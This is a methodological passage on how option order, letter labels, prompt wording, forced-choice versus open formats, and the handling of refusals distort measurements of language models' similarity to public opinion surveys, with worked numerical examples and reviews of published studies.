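### Separating letters from positions

Since "A" is always the first option in the usual test, A-bias could come from the letter or from the position. Separating them takes prompts in which the letters are out of order. For two options there are four combinations, shown here with invented probabilities for a model that is drawn to both:

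| Options as listed | Letter and place of "economy" | Probability of "economy" |
|---|---|---|
| A. Economy, B. Democracy | A, first | 0.70 |
| A. Democracy, B. Economy | B, second | 0.30 |
| B. Economy, A. Democracy | B, first | 0.40 |
| B. Democracy, A. Economy | A, second | 0.60 |

The economy averages 0.65 when labeled "A" and 0.35 when labeled "B", a label effect of 0.30. It averages 0.55 when listed first and 0.45 when listed second, a position effect of 0.10. The usual test uses only the top two rows, where the two effects add up to a gap of 0.40. From those rows alone, the gap could be due to either the label or the position.

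Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran this kind of test on several families of base models, collecting 3,000 answer distributions per question with letter labels and answer positions shuffled independently. Labels and positions both had statistically significant effects on most questions. Label bias was more common and persisted in models of all sizes, while position effects became less common as models grew. With 3,000 distributions per question, a test can detect quite small effects, so a statistically significant effect would not necessarily change a country's rank.

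They suspected that the bias towards "A" comes partly from ordinary English, in which many sentences begin with the word "A". To check, they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often. The small models then favoured "I". This suggests that some of the probability a researcher records for option A may come from the model predicting the start of a sentence.

Neutral labels only partly solved the problem. When the options were labeled with letters of similar frequency, starting with R, S, N and L, label bias became somewhat less common but position effects became substantially more common. Without a strong label cue, the models seem to have relied more on the order of the options. Changing the labels is therefore a useful test, but it is a poor substitute for varying the order.

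### What averaging can and cannot repair

Averaging over orders stops a preference for one letter or position from favouring any particular option. In the example with the economy and democracy, it removes the accident of which option the survey designers listed first. It can't show why a result is even. Three models could have the same order-averaged answer of 0.5:

| | Economy listed first | Democracy listed first | Average | A-bias |
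|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between the options | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drawn to "A" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always answers "A" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the top row describes a model that treats the two options alike, and its even split is still not evidence of a divided opinion. The bottom row describes a model whose answers carry no information about democracy or the economy. Readers cannot tell the three cases apart if a paper reports only the averages. This matters because order-averaged answers are often close to even, and an even answer scores well against any divided population.

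Averaging over the two answer orders can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model would favour the economy by 73 to 27 if letters had no effect. This corresponds to log-odds of about 1, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of one option divided by that of the other. Suppose also that the letter "A" adds 4 to the log-odds of the option it labels. When the economy comes first, its log-odds are 1 + 4 = 5, a probability of 0.993. When it comes second, they are 1 − 4 = −3, a probability of 0.047. The average probability is 0.52, compared with 0.73 without the letter effect.

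Averaging the log-odds instead gives (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which is a probability of 0.73 again. This works only if the letter's effect adds to the log-odds and is the same in both orders, which a researcher would have to check for each model. The method also needs token probabilities, because a model that favors one letter this strongly would give it in almost all of 50 sampled answers, and the log-odds can't be estimated from those. Still, a large gap between the two kinds of average is a useful sign that the layout is dominating the answers.

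### Reordering the OpinionQA questions

Santurkar and colleagues had tested OpinionQA for order effects themselves, with a more reassuring result. They shuffled each question's options once, gave every model the same shuffled version and repeated the whole analysis. They report that scores fell slightly for all models, but that the ranking of the models and the groups each model resembled most stayed largely the same.

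Their detailed results mostly support this, with some exceptions. The table gives the similarity to people in the Northeast of the United States, and the political lean of each model, calculated as its similarity to liberals minus its similarity to very conservative people:

| | Northeast, survey order | Northeast, shuffled | Lean, survey order | Lean, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (base) | 0.819 | 0.809 | −0.013 | −0.022 |
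| davinci (base) | 0.788 | 0.799 | +0.002 | −0.010 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.713 | 0.668 | +0.018 | +0.044 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.764 | 0.713 | +0.033 | +0.055 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.704 | 0.686 | +0.060 | +0.069 |

The three instruction-tuned models in the table lean towards liberals with the options in either order, but the size of the lean depends on the order. The lean of text-davinci-001 more than doubled after shuffling, and the group it matched best changed from moderates to liberals. The direction of these leans is therefore more reliable than a comparison of how strongly two models lean.

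When the options were shuffled, davinci's score rose by 0.011 in the Northeast, while the other eight models' scores fell by between 0.002 and 0.051. Santurkar and colleagues think the drop came at least partly from how the human answers were collected. Pew's respondents saw the options in scale order, and people are sensitive to order too, so a model given a shuffled list is no longer answering under the same conditions. This is reasonable, but it can't be the whole explanation, because every model was compared with the same human answers, and one score rose while others fell by about 0.05.

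The scoring method may account for some of the difference. When a scale is in its natural order, the first option is an extreme, such as "a great deal", so a model that favours the first position puts more probability on one end of the scale. Shuffling moves some of that probability to the middle, which the Wasserstein distance penalises less. If people's answers were spread evenly over four options, a model that always chose the first would score 0.50 in scale order and about 0.58 on average after shuffling, even though only the order of the options had changed.

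A single shuffle also differs from averaging over many orders, because each question is still asked in one order and keeps the bias that order produces. These biases partly cancel over 1,498 questions, so an overall average can look stable even when the answers to individual questions are not. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over many orders for each question and found that this had a large effect on model rankings. Rankings are probably less robust than the overall average, since models differ in how strongly they respond to order.

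### Instructions, paraphrases and typing errors

The same appendix to OpinionQA includes a test of the prompt's wording, on 500 questions. Santurkar and colleagues compared their standard prompt, which has no instruction, with one that told the model to select one of the listed options and another that also showed an example of the format. The effect of the example was larger for some models than the effect of shuffling the options:

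| | Similarity to the US public, standard prompt | With instruction and example |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.826 | 0.832 |
| j1-jumbo | 0.819 | 0.843 |
| j1-grande | 0.815 | 0.849 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.804 | 0.853 |
| davinci | 0.793 | 0.852 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.764 | 0.753 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.699 | 0.684 |

The order of the top five models almost exactly reverses between the two prompts. The smallest, ada, drops from first to fifth, while davinci rises from fifth to second. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models stay below the others with either prompt. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that the models' relative ranking is unchanged, which is true of this broad division but not of the order within the upper group.

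*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) included an example in the prompt when it put 193 World Values Survey questions to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Showing an example is a common way to get answers in a usable format, but this one ended with "Answer: C", which may have had its own effect on the answers. A model influenced by this would shift towards the third option, which is an inner one on a four-point scale. Varying the letter from question to question would keep the example from favouring the same position throughout.

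Label bias persists when the prompt is reworded. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried eight other prompts on the models they could run themselves. Some named the survey, some addressed the model as "you", some added the OpinionQA instructions, and others used an interview format or the chat format from Durmus and colleagues. The findings were much the same with all eight, though individual answers may still differ a good deal between prompts.

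It is harder to say how often the answers differ. *The Generation Gap* (2024) used eight versions of the prompt for 249 World Values Survey questions, and the answers were inconsistent on 56.3 per cent of them. The disagreement was often limited. On 68.1 per cent of the questions, at least six of the eight prompts gave the majority answer. On 95.5 per cent, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or one next to it. This last figure is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because on a four-point scale an inner option and its neighbours make up three of the four options.

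Wording tests can suffer from label bias. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, took 40 questions asking whether something was acceptable and rewrote them to ask whether it should be forbidden. People tend to be more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden, although the two mean the same thing. The test compares how often a model answers "No" to the original question and "Yes" to the new one. In both versions "Yes" was option A and "No" was option B, so a model's preference for one letter could also produce a difference.

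A model that answered "A" 80 per cent of the time, whatever the question, would choose "No" in 20 per cent of its answers to the original and "Yes" in 80 per cent of its answers to the new version, a difference of −60 percentage points. The measured difference was −60.35 for Meta's base model Llama 2 7B, and −55.1 and −42.2 for the two larger Llama 2 models. These figures could reflect a strong reaction to the word "forbidden", but a preference for the letter "A" would be enough to produce them. Swapping "Yes" and "No" in half of the prompts would have distinguished the two explanations.

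### Whether the biases resemble people's

Order effects would be less of a problem for some purposes if models reacted to a question's layout as people do. A simulated sample that reproduced human order effects could even help pollsters test a questionnaire. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models for human-like reactions, sampling 50 answers to each version of a question. Their order test used 271 questions from OpinionQA, each with its answer options in the original order and in reverse.

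In written surveys, people tend to favour options near the top of the list, which is called primacy. Tjuatja and colleagues found a significant average change that they count as human-like in all three Llama 2 base models, with values of 24.9, 45.8 and 5.1 for the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions. Of the six instruction-tuned models, four changed significantly in the opposite direction, by about 9 to 11, while Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no significant change.

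The direction of these effects is less certain than the difference between base and tuned models, because the published formula can be read in two ways. It subtracts the count for the first option in the original question from the count for the last option in the reversed question. If the letters in the formula refer to positions in the list, both counts are for the same answer, and a positive value means that the answer was chosen more often when it was listed last, which is the opposite of primacy. If the letters refer to the options as originally numbered, the counts are for two different answers, and the difference depends on the model's preference between them as well as their positions.

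The tests with spelling errors are easier to interpret. Earlier research had found that people's answers hardly change when a question contains typing errors or words with scrambled letters, so any consistent change in a model's answers is unlike human behavior. The answers of all nine models changed significantly in at least some of these tests. On the questions used for the order test, scrambling letters inside words moved the answers of Llama 2 70B Chat by 15.0, while reversing the options had moved them by only 0.5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 16.0 and 2.7. In 23 of the 29 comparisons where such errors changed the answers of both a Llama 2 base model and its chat version, the chat version's answers changed more.

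People also react less to the form of a question when they are sure of their opinion. Tjuatja and colleagues report that seven of the nine models showed no relationship between how concentrated a model's answers to a question were and how much order and wording affected them. A good OpinionQA score did not predict human-like reactions either. GPT-3.5 Turbo and a related model had almost the same score but reacted very differently to changes in the questions.

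Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran a larger test on World Values Survey questions, with nine models, ten kinds of prompt change and more than 167,000 simulated interviews. All nine models favoured the last option. Larger models were generally more robust, but every model remained sensitive to paraphrasing and to several changes made at once. Testing one change at a time identifies the source of a shift, but because combined changes also affect answers, the total uncertainty may be larger than any single test shows.

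Whether a preference for the last option is human-like depends on how respondents received the questions. People who read the options themselves tend to favor the first, but people who hear an interviewer read them aloud can favor the last. Some of the research that Tjuatja and colleagues cite concerns this effect. A model that favors the last option might therefore resemble respondents in a telephone poll more than those who filled in a form. Even then, the biases would cancel only if they were also the same size on each question.

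The preferences for the last option and for "A" do not necessarily contradict each other, since the studies used different models, prompts and questions. Together they rule out a fixed correction, such as always subtracting a few points from the first option, so the bias has to be measured for each model and prompt. This is especially important for the largest models of 2026, because Dominguez-Olmedo, Santurkar, Tjuatja and their colleagues tested models from GPT-4's generation or earlier. Their figures may overstate or understate the problem in current systems.

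### Choosing the orders for a scale

Most survey questions have ordered options, which makes shuffling them awkward. Of the 193 World Values Survey questions that Williams and colleagues used, only 18 had options with no natural order. For the rest, a random order produces lists that no respondent would have seen, such as "not too much", "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not at all". This may make the question harder for a model, so a change in its answers could come from the added difficulty instead of the options' positions.

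The main alternative is to present the scale only forwards and backwards. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, which compared people with eleven models of up to 70 billion parameters. Participants rated short descriptions, for instance of a job applicant whose education, gender and party varied at random. Each model received the rating scale in its original form and in a version that kept the numbers in place but reversed the order of their labels. In the hiring task, which had 192 descriptions, each model rated every description 200 times with each version of the scale, for a total of 76,800 ratings per model.

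On that task's five-point scale, a model biased toward answering 4 would seem eager to hire in the original version and reluctant in the reversed one. When the researcher converts the reversed ratings back, the 4 becomes a 2, and the two ratings average 3, the midpoint. Because the number 4 is in fourth place in both versions, the method offsets bias toward the number and bias toward the position together, but can't distinguish between them.

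Using only two directions has a less obvious cost, which an extreme case brings out. Imagine a model that ignores the content of a question and always gives the four positions probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08. A researcher puts Pew's question about the national economy to it and scores the answers against the American and Swedish figures given at the start, without the "don't know" answers and with the Wasserstein-based score from OpinionQA:

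| Order of the options | Model's answers, from "very good" to "very bad" (per cent) | Similarity to the United States | Similarity to Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very good" first | 55, 25, 12, 8 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| "Very bad" first | 8, 12, 25, 55 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Average of these two | 31.5, 18.5, 18.5, 31.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The model's answers resemble Swedish opinion when the options run in one direction and American opinion when they run in the other, although only the layout affects its answers. Averaging the two directions removes the tilt towards one end of the scale, but it also makes opinion look polarised, with 63 per cent of answers at the extremes, because the first option is an extreme in both directions. A model that favours the middle of the list would produce a false consensus in the same way. Only averaging over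 every possible order removes this effect.

Which orders to use depends on the question and on what the answers are meant to stand for:

- **All orders** suit questions with unordered options, such as a choice between political parties. Four options need 24 prompts, five need 120 and seven need 5,040, so beyond about five options a random sample of orders is more practical.
- **Forward and reversed** is a sensible default for scales. It keeps the list readable and costs two prompts per question. The two results should be reported separately as well as averaged, since the gap between them shows how far the layout matters.
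- **The order the respondents saw** makes most sense for a prediction, because human order effects are then part of what the model has to predict. It also allows comparison with earlier studies such as OpinionQA. It leaves the model's own bias in place, however, so it needs at least one reversed run as a check.

Option order can also affect the percentages a model states, so the same checks apply to them. If the pollster reversed the scale for half of the respondents, using both the forward and reversed prompts also matches what respondents saw.

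Assuming four options per question, a set the size of OpinionQA takes 2,996 prompts to run with the options in forward and reversed order, and 35,952 to run in all 24 orders. A researcher can add all 24 orders for a random 100 questions, using 2,400 more prompts, to see whether the model favours the ends or the middle of the list. If two countries change places in the ranking between the forward and reversed runs, the results give no basis for ranking one above the other.

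## Forced choices, open answers and refusals

Reversing a scale reorders the options, but the model still has to pick one. Of 25 earlier studies that Libovický lists, 22 prompted the model for a categorical answer, such as an option or a score. When models can answer freely, they often argue both sides of a question, decline to take a position, or take the opposite position from their multiple-choice answer.

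### Why surveys use closed questions

A closed question gives respondents a fixed list of answers, while an open question lets them answer in their own words. Pollsters mainly use closed questions because free-text answers are slow to analyse. Someone has to read each answer and assign it to a category before anyone can calculate the share of respondents in each category. Santurkar and colleagues used survey questions for much the same reason, since replies to a fully open question vary so widely that it is hard to extract an opinion from them.

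People can escape a closed question more easily than a model can. If someone tells an interviewer that they have no opinion, the interviewer can record "don't know", even if that wasn't one of the options read out. A forced choice, which is a prompt that tells the model to pick one listed option and nothing else, removes this way out. The other common formats keep it open to some degree:

| Format | What the model receives | What the researcher records | Main weakness |
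|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The question, the options and an instruction to pick one | The option | The model may state a position it would not otherwise have stated |
| Closed question with "don't know" | The same, with "don't know" among the options | The option, including "don't know" | The human respondents may not have been offered "don't know" |
| Closed question with free reply | The question and the options, with no instruction to pick one | The option, if the reply settles on one | Many replies fit no option |
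| Open question, coded afterwards | The question alone | The position that a coder finds in the reply | The coder makes mistakes |

The right format depends on what the answers are meant to represent. If they represent the positions a model expresses to users, open questions are suitable because they come closest to what users read. If they represent a simulated sample, the model should get the same format as the human respondents. If they are predictions of survey results, the researcher asks for percentages, and a model that declines has not done the task.

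### Answers without a forced choice

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested how language models answer when the prompt does not instruct them to choose an option. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the rich are too highly taxed". Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and the test places them on an economic and a social axis. Because the test does not supply answers from a representative sample, it can show that a format changes a model's answers, but not whether the change brings them closer to those of a country's population.

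Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to force a choice. In their own experiment, they gave ten instruction-tuned models each proposition with its four options and no further instruction. They counted a reply as valid if it chose exactly one option.

| Model | Valid answers (per cent) | Propositions answered, out of 62 |
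|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 75.8 | 47 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 71.0 | 44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2 | 28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 version | 1.6 | 1 |
| Older GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, Zephyr 7B | 0 | 0 |

The tenth model, Llama 2 70B, fell between the two smaller Llama 2 models. All 12 earlier studies had tested GPT-3.5, and several had tested no other model. Without a forced choice, they would have had almost no data.

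Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies, ten from each model. In 95 of them, the model stated that it could not express an opinion, usually because it was an AI. Most replies still discussed the proposition, with 63 giving arguments for both sides and 22 for one side. Only 6 refused to answer at all.

The refusal rate depends heavily on how refusal is defined. It is 6 per cent among these replies if a refusal means giving no answer, but 69 per cent if it means declining to take a position, because the replies that argued both sides then count too. Another 22 replies were one-sided and contain a position of some kind, but a program searching for option labels discards them. The two readers disagreed on 18 of the 100 replies, and 10 of those disagreements were about whether the reply was a refusal.

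Röttger and colleagues also tried four ways of forcing a choice. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label. The next added that it had to pick one of the four options, and the two strongest added that the user would otherwise lose their job, or would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The effect varied greatly by model:

- Mistral 7B version 0.1 gave a valid answer every time with all four prompts.
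- Both versions of GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6 per cent of the time.
- The Llama 2 models complied with the two plain instructions but largely stopped giving valid answers when the prompt mentioned the job or the grandmother.
- Both versions of GPT-4 gave few valid answers or none, whatever the prompt.

A study that reports only that it "used a forced choice" leaves out information that readers need. Röttger and colleagues found that earlier papers often omitted the exact prompts.

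They also object to forced choices in principle, arguing that a side the model takes only under pressure is poor evidence of its values. This is convincing if the answers are read as the positions a model expresses to users, because an ordinary user would have received the disclaimer and the arguments for both sides. It has less force against a study that only compares models on an artificial task. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and manageable basis for large comparisons. It accepts that fixed choices cannot capture open-ended reasoning, and limits its conclusions to positions on that test.

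The same study cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way politically on a range of questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results give this some support. When they reworded the multiple-choice prompt in ten ways, Mistral and GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, although their positions within it moved a good deal. But agreement between questionnaires is weaker evidence if they all force a choice, because they would share any bias that the format introduces.

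### The same proposition in two formats

Röttger and colleagues compared the formats directly by replacing the options with requests for free text, using Mistral 7B version 0.1 and the newer GPT-3.5. They used ten templates to ask for an opinion on the proposition, for example in a blog post, podcast or newspaper commentary. GPT-4 then classified each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neither.

On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed in most of the multiple-choice prompts and disagreed in most of the open ones. Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

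Rewording a proposition also changes answers, so the effect of format has to be compared with the effect of rewording. Within the multiple-choice format, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 propositions and Mistral to 14. But a proposition counted as contradictory if the answer to just one of its ten paraphrases contradicted the others, whereas a reversal between formats required the majority answer to change. The format therefore seems to have had a much larger effect than rewording.

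All the reversals ran from agreement to disagreement, which makes their political meaning hard to interpret. Röttger and colleagues report that most of the changes moved the models to the right on the economic axis (66.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 70.0 per cent for Mistral) and towards the libertarian end of the social axis (84.6 and 69.2 per cent). However, the direction depends on how the test words its propositions. A model that stops agreeing that the rich are too highly taxed moves left, and one that stops agreeing that land shouldn't be a commodity moves right. A general tendency to agree with short statements, or to disagree in essays, could therefore produce the same pattern without any political cause. Survey researchers call the first tendency acquiescence in people, and a test with equal numbers of propositions worded in each direction would help to separate it from opinion.

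The open prompts still limited how the models could answer. To keep the two formats comparable, Röttger and colleagues told the models to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing. Without that instruction, the models would probably have given more neutral replies and refusals.

Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, put the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test to six open-weight models, including Llama 3 8B and OLMo 7B. They used ten closed prompts, which asked the model to pick an option and explain it, and ten open prompts, which let it answer freely. They combined each prompt with each of 21 personas, such as a 65-year-old or someone on the far right, which gave 26,040 replies per model and 156,240 in all. Another language model sorted the open replies into the same options, or into "none" if they took no side.

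Without a persona, Llama 3 mostly agreed with the propositions in the closed format. In the open format, it more often disagreed, refused or stayed neutral. Wright and colleagues measured such gaps with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Suppose a model agrees in 90 per cent of its closed answers and disagrees in 10 per cent, while in its open answers it agrees in 40 per cent, disagrees in 40 per cent and does neither in 20 per cent. The distance is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, so half of the answers would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other.

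The gap between formats was much smaller for left-leaning personas in all six models, which Wright and colleagues take as further evidence that the models lean left by default. A model whose answers are stable across personas may still be unstable across formats. Personas had less effect on OLMo's closed answers than on any other model's, yet OLMo generally had much larger gaps between formats.

### Evidence that larger models are more consistent

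Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics, both controversial (such as euthanasia) and uncontroversial (such as Thanksgiving). Paraphrases and translations into four languages brought the total to about 8,000 questions. The main models, which included Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, were larger than Wright's, with at least 34 billion parameters. The researchers used token probabilities to score multiple-choice answers and Llama 3 to judge which side each open-ended reply supported.

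They found the large models relatively consistent across formats, paraphrases, translations and related questions. Open answers were somewhat less consistent than multiple-choice ones. For example, Yi's answers to related questions on a topic were 27 per cent more consistent in the multiple-choice format, and those of a Japanese model from Stability AI were 57 per cent more consistent. Llama 2 showed the opposite pattern, with a difference of 20 per cent. However, these percentages compare consistency within each format, so a model could be perfectly consistent in both and still give opposite answers from one format to the other.

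Moore and colleagues also defined a measure of agreement between formats, an average divergence related to the Jensen–Shannon measures. For questions with two options, it runs from 0 for identical answers to about 0.46 for a complete reversal. A model that completely reversed its answer on 19 of 62 questions and gave identical answers to the rest would average 19/62 × 0.46 = 0.14. A model can therefore have a seemingly low average while contradicting itself on almost a third of the questions, so "relatively consistent" and "reverses on one proposition in three" can describe similar behavior.

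Moore and colleagues also asked plain questions that mostly called for a yes or a no, while the Political Compass Test uses provocative statements. Many of the topics in their study were uncontroversial, and models were more consistent on those. Model size probably matters too, but none of the experiments isolates its effect. Moore and colleagues tested 165 people on paraphrases and related questions, and the large models did as well or better. They did not test people on open answers, so there is no human standard for this comparison.

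The dispute continues in later work on culture. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan and Casper, 2025) tests the assumption that a model's similarity to a culture comes from the model rather than from the design of the evaluation. It concludes that survey-based methods have significant limitations, and its case study shows that narrow experiments and selective evidence can give an incomplete picture. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) challenges the closed format and recommends more flexible evaluations focused on specific cultural proxies, or measurable stand-ins for a culture.

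### How much a format can change similarity to a country

Libovický compared models with a population, which none of the Political Compass experiments did, but he varied the format less. He asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for only a number in one version and for a justification followed by a number in the other. The table gives the mean squared difference between the models' average answers and those of Americans, with all scales converted to a 0 to 1 range.

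| Model | Number only | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.059 | 0.125 |

Having the models write a justification before answering brought three of them closer to Americans and moved the fourth further away. On the same measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. The change of format moved EuroLLM by nearly as much as the difference between Germany and Iran, and EuroLLM ranked second closest to Americans in one format and last in the other. These figures come from sampled answers, and some of the shifts reverse when the software always picks the most likely token.

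### Whether newer models still refuse

Röttger and colleagues tested models from 2023. More recent open models comply more readily, at least with simple rating tasks. In their rating experiments, Weeber and colleagues told models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral families to answer with a number only. The instruction-tuned models refused only a few times, for instance by responding that they could not make a hiring decision. Base models gave invalid answers far more often, in many cases because they wrote other text or listed several options. Among the human participants, between 0.2 and 0.8 per cent of answers were invalid.

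These low refusal rates may not carry over to opinion surveys, because rating a job applicant is a different task from giving an opinion on abortion. The rates also come only from open models. The two versions of GPT-4 were the most resistant to forcing in 2024, and none of the experiments here covers the leading commercial models of 2026. Anyone who tests those models has to measure the share of valid answers again, which takes one run of the questionnaire without a forced choice.

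### Coding free text

Open answers don't force the model to choose from fixed options, but researchers have to sort them into categories before comparing them with a survey. When there are thousands of answers, they usually have another language model do the coding and check it against human coders on a small sample. They often report agreement between coders as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

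| | Coder | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Coder's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.93 | 99–100% |
| Wright and colleagues | A Mistral model | 0.59 with five categories, 0.68 with three | 87% |
| Moore and colleagues | Llama 3 | 0.7, between three language models | |

GPT-4 may be the better coder, but Röttger and colleagues also gave it easier replies to code. Their prompts demanded a clear stance, and only 5 per cent of the 200 replies they checked took neither side. More natural answers are likely to be harder to code.

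Wright and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other less when they had to separate "agree" from "strongly agree" as well as agreement from disagreement. This is a serious problem for comparisons with surveys, because many survey scales record strength of opinion. A researcher can merge the strength categories in both the model's answers and the survey's, but can then no longer tell whether the model and the public hold a view equally strongly. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) does this. It seeks more naturalistic replies from a model, calculates the share in favour of each topic, and correlates those shares with the shares in the World Values Survey. Most pairs of countries in that study correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95, so a high correlation with one country does little to show that the model matches that country rather than another.

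Moore and colleagues' figure measures agreement among Llama 3, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, with no human judgement for comparison. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that language models may all miss the same features of a text. Llama 3 also coded some of its own answers.

Coding errors do more than add noise. They pull the shares towards the middle, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model agrees with a statement in 20 per cent of its replies and disagrees in 80, and that the coder classifies 87 per cent of each kind correctly. The share that the coder reports as agreeing is

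0.20 × 0.87 + 0.80 × 0.13 = 0.174 + 0.104 = 0.278

Against a public that splits 60 to 40 in favour, the Jensen–Shannon similarity rises from 0.65 to 0.72, although the model's replies are the same. If both error rates are known, their effect can be removed: (0.278 − 0.13)/(0.87 − 0.13) = 0.20. In practice the rates are estimates, and an accuracy of 87 per cent measured on 100 replies, as in Wright and colleagues' test, has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The error rate may also differ between models or topics, in which case the same correction would not be accurate for all of them.

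Reducing a reply to a position also discards the text that users read. Wright and colleagues searched the open replies for recurring arguments, which they call tropes. They split about 70,000 replies into sentences, grouped sentences with similar meanings, and kept groups of at least ten sentences that contained a reason for the position taken, which left 584 arguments. On propositions about social values, 32 of these arguments appeared with far-left, mainstream and far-right personas alike, although the models' multiple-choice answers under those personas differed starkly. One shared argument was that marijuana is less harmful than other, legal substances.

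The method's filtering discarded 95 per cent of the sentences, and its groups depend on settings that the researchers chose by hand. But it shows that two models, or one model with two personas, can score very differently on a survey while giving users many of the same arguments.

### Refusals that the score hides

Santurkar and colleagues calculated each model's refusal rate by dividing the probability of the refusal letter by the total probability of all the option letters. This rate leaves out refusals that a model would write in words. Suppose the letters for substantive answers have a combined probability of 0.196, the refusal letter has 0.004, and the remaining 0.80 is on words that would open a disclaimer. The refusal rate is then 0.004/0.200, or 2 per cent, even though the model would usually decline if it were allowed to write freely. Researchers have to read a model's replies to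 find out how often it declines.

A refusal can also count as an opinion. The GlobalOpinionQA question about sex between unmarried adults includes the option "Depends on the situation". The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave this option a probability of 67.3 per cent. In a written reply, it chose the same option and added that, as an AI system, it did not make moral judgements.

A person who gives that answer usually means that such relationships are right in some circumstances and wrong in others, which is a moral view. The model's reply begins with the same words but then withdraws the judgement, and a score based on the option letter treats the two as identical. If every such choice were a refusal, only 32.7 per cent of the model's probability on this question would be on answers that express a view. Options such as "neither agree nor disagree" and "both equally" carry the same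 risk, so it is worth sampling full replies to questions with these options and counting how many contain a disclaimer.

### Scoring a model that declines 70 times in 100

How a researcher treats refusals can decide the result. Suppose a researcher puts a statement to a model 100 times. The model declines to take a position in 70 replies, agrees in 24 and disagrees in 6. In the reference distribution, 57 per cent of people agree, 38 per cent disagree and 5 per cent say they don't know. The scores below use the same Jensen–Shannon formula as the earlier examples.

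With refusals dropped, the model's 30 remaining replies split 80 to 20. Without the "don't knows", the public splits 60 to 40 (57/95 to 38/95). The midpoint of the two splits is 70 to 30.

- KL(P, M) = 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.7) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.3) = 0.154 − 0.117 = 0.037
- KL(Q, M) = 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.3) = −0.133 + 0.166 = 0.033
- divergence = 0.035, distance = 0.187, similarity = 0.81

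Counting refusals as "don't know" changes the model's distribution to 24, 6 and 70 per cent. The public's is 57, 38 and 5, and the midpoint between the two is 40.5, 22 and 37.5.

- KL(P, M) = −0.181 − 0.112 + 0.630 = 0.337
- KL(Q, M) = 0.281 + 0.300 − 0.145 = 0.435
- divergence = 0.386, distance = 0.621, similarity = 0.38

The researcher reports refusals separately from the similarity score. The similarity is 0.81 among the replies that took a side. The model refused to answer 70 per cent of the time, while 5 per cent of the public said "don't know".

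The same 100 replies therefore score 0.81 or 0.38, depending on whether refusals are counted. Dropping the refusals can make a model that usually declines to answer appear similar to the public. It also leaves only 30 replies, so the 80 per cent agreement has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 4 if all 100 replies had been usable.

Dropping the refusals also doesn't show what a forced choice would have produced, because the 30 usable replies don't rule out any of the following results. If all 70 refusals became agreement, the model would split 94 to 6 and score 0.64. If they all became disagreement, it would split 24 to 76 and score 0.69. If 36 became agreement and 34 became disagreement, it would match the public exactly and score 1.

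Counting refusals as "don't know" can also distort comparisons between countries. Suppose that in a second country 45 per cent of people agree, 30 per cent disagree and 25 per cent don't know. Those with an opinion split 60 to 40, as in the first country, so both countries score 0.81 if refusals are dropped. If refusals count as "don't know", the second country scores 0.59 and the first 0.38. The model would seem closer to the second country only because more people there said they didn't know.

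A survey respondent who says "don't know" may lack information, may not have thought about the issue, or may not want to share their opinion with a stranger. A model's disclaimer probably results more from how its developer trained it than from any of these causes.

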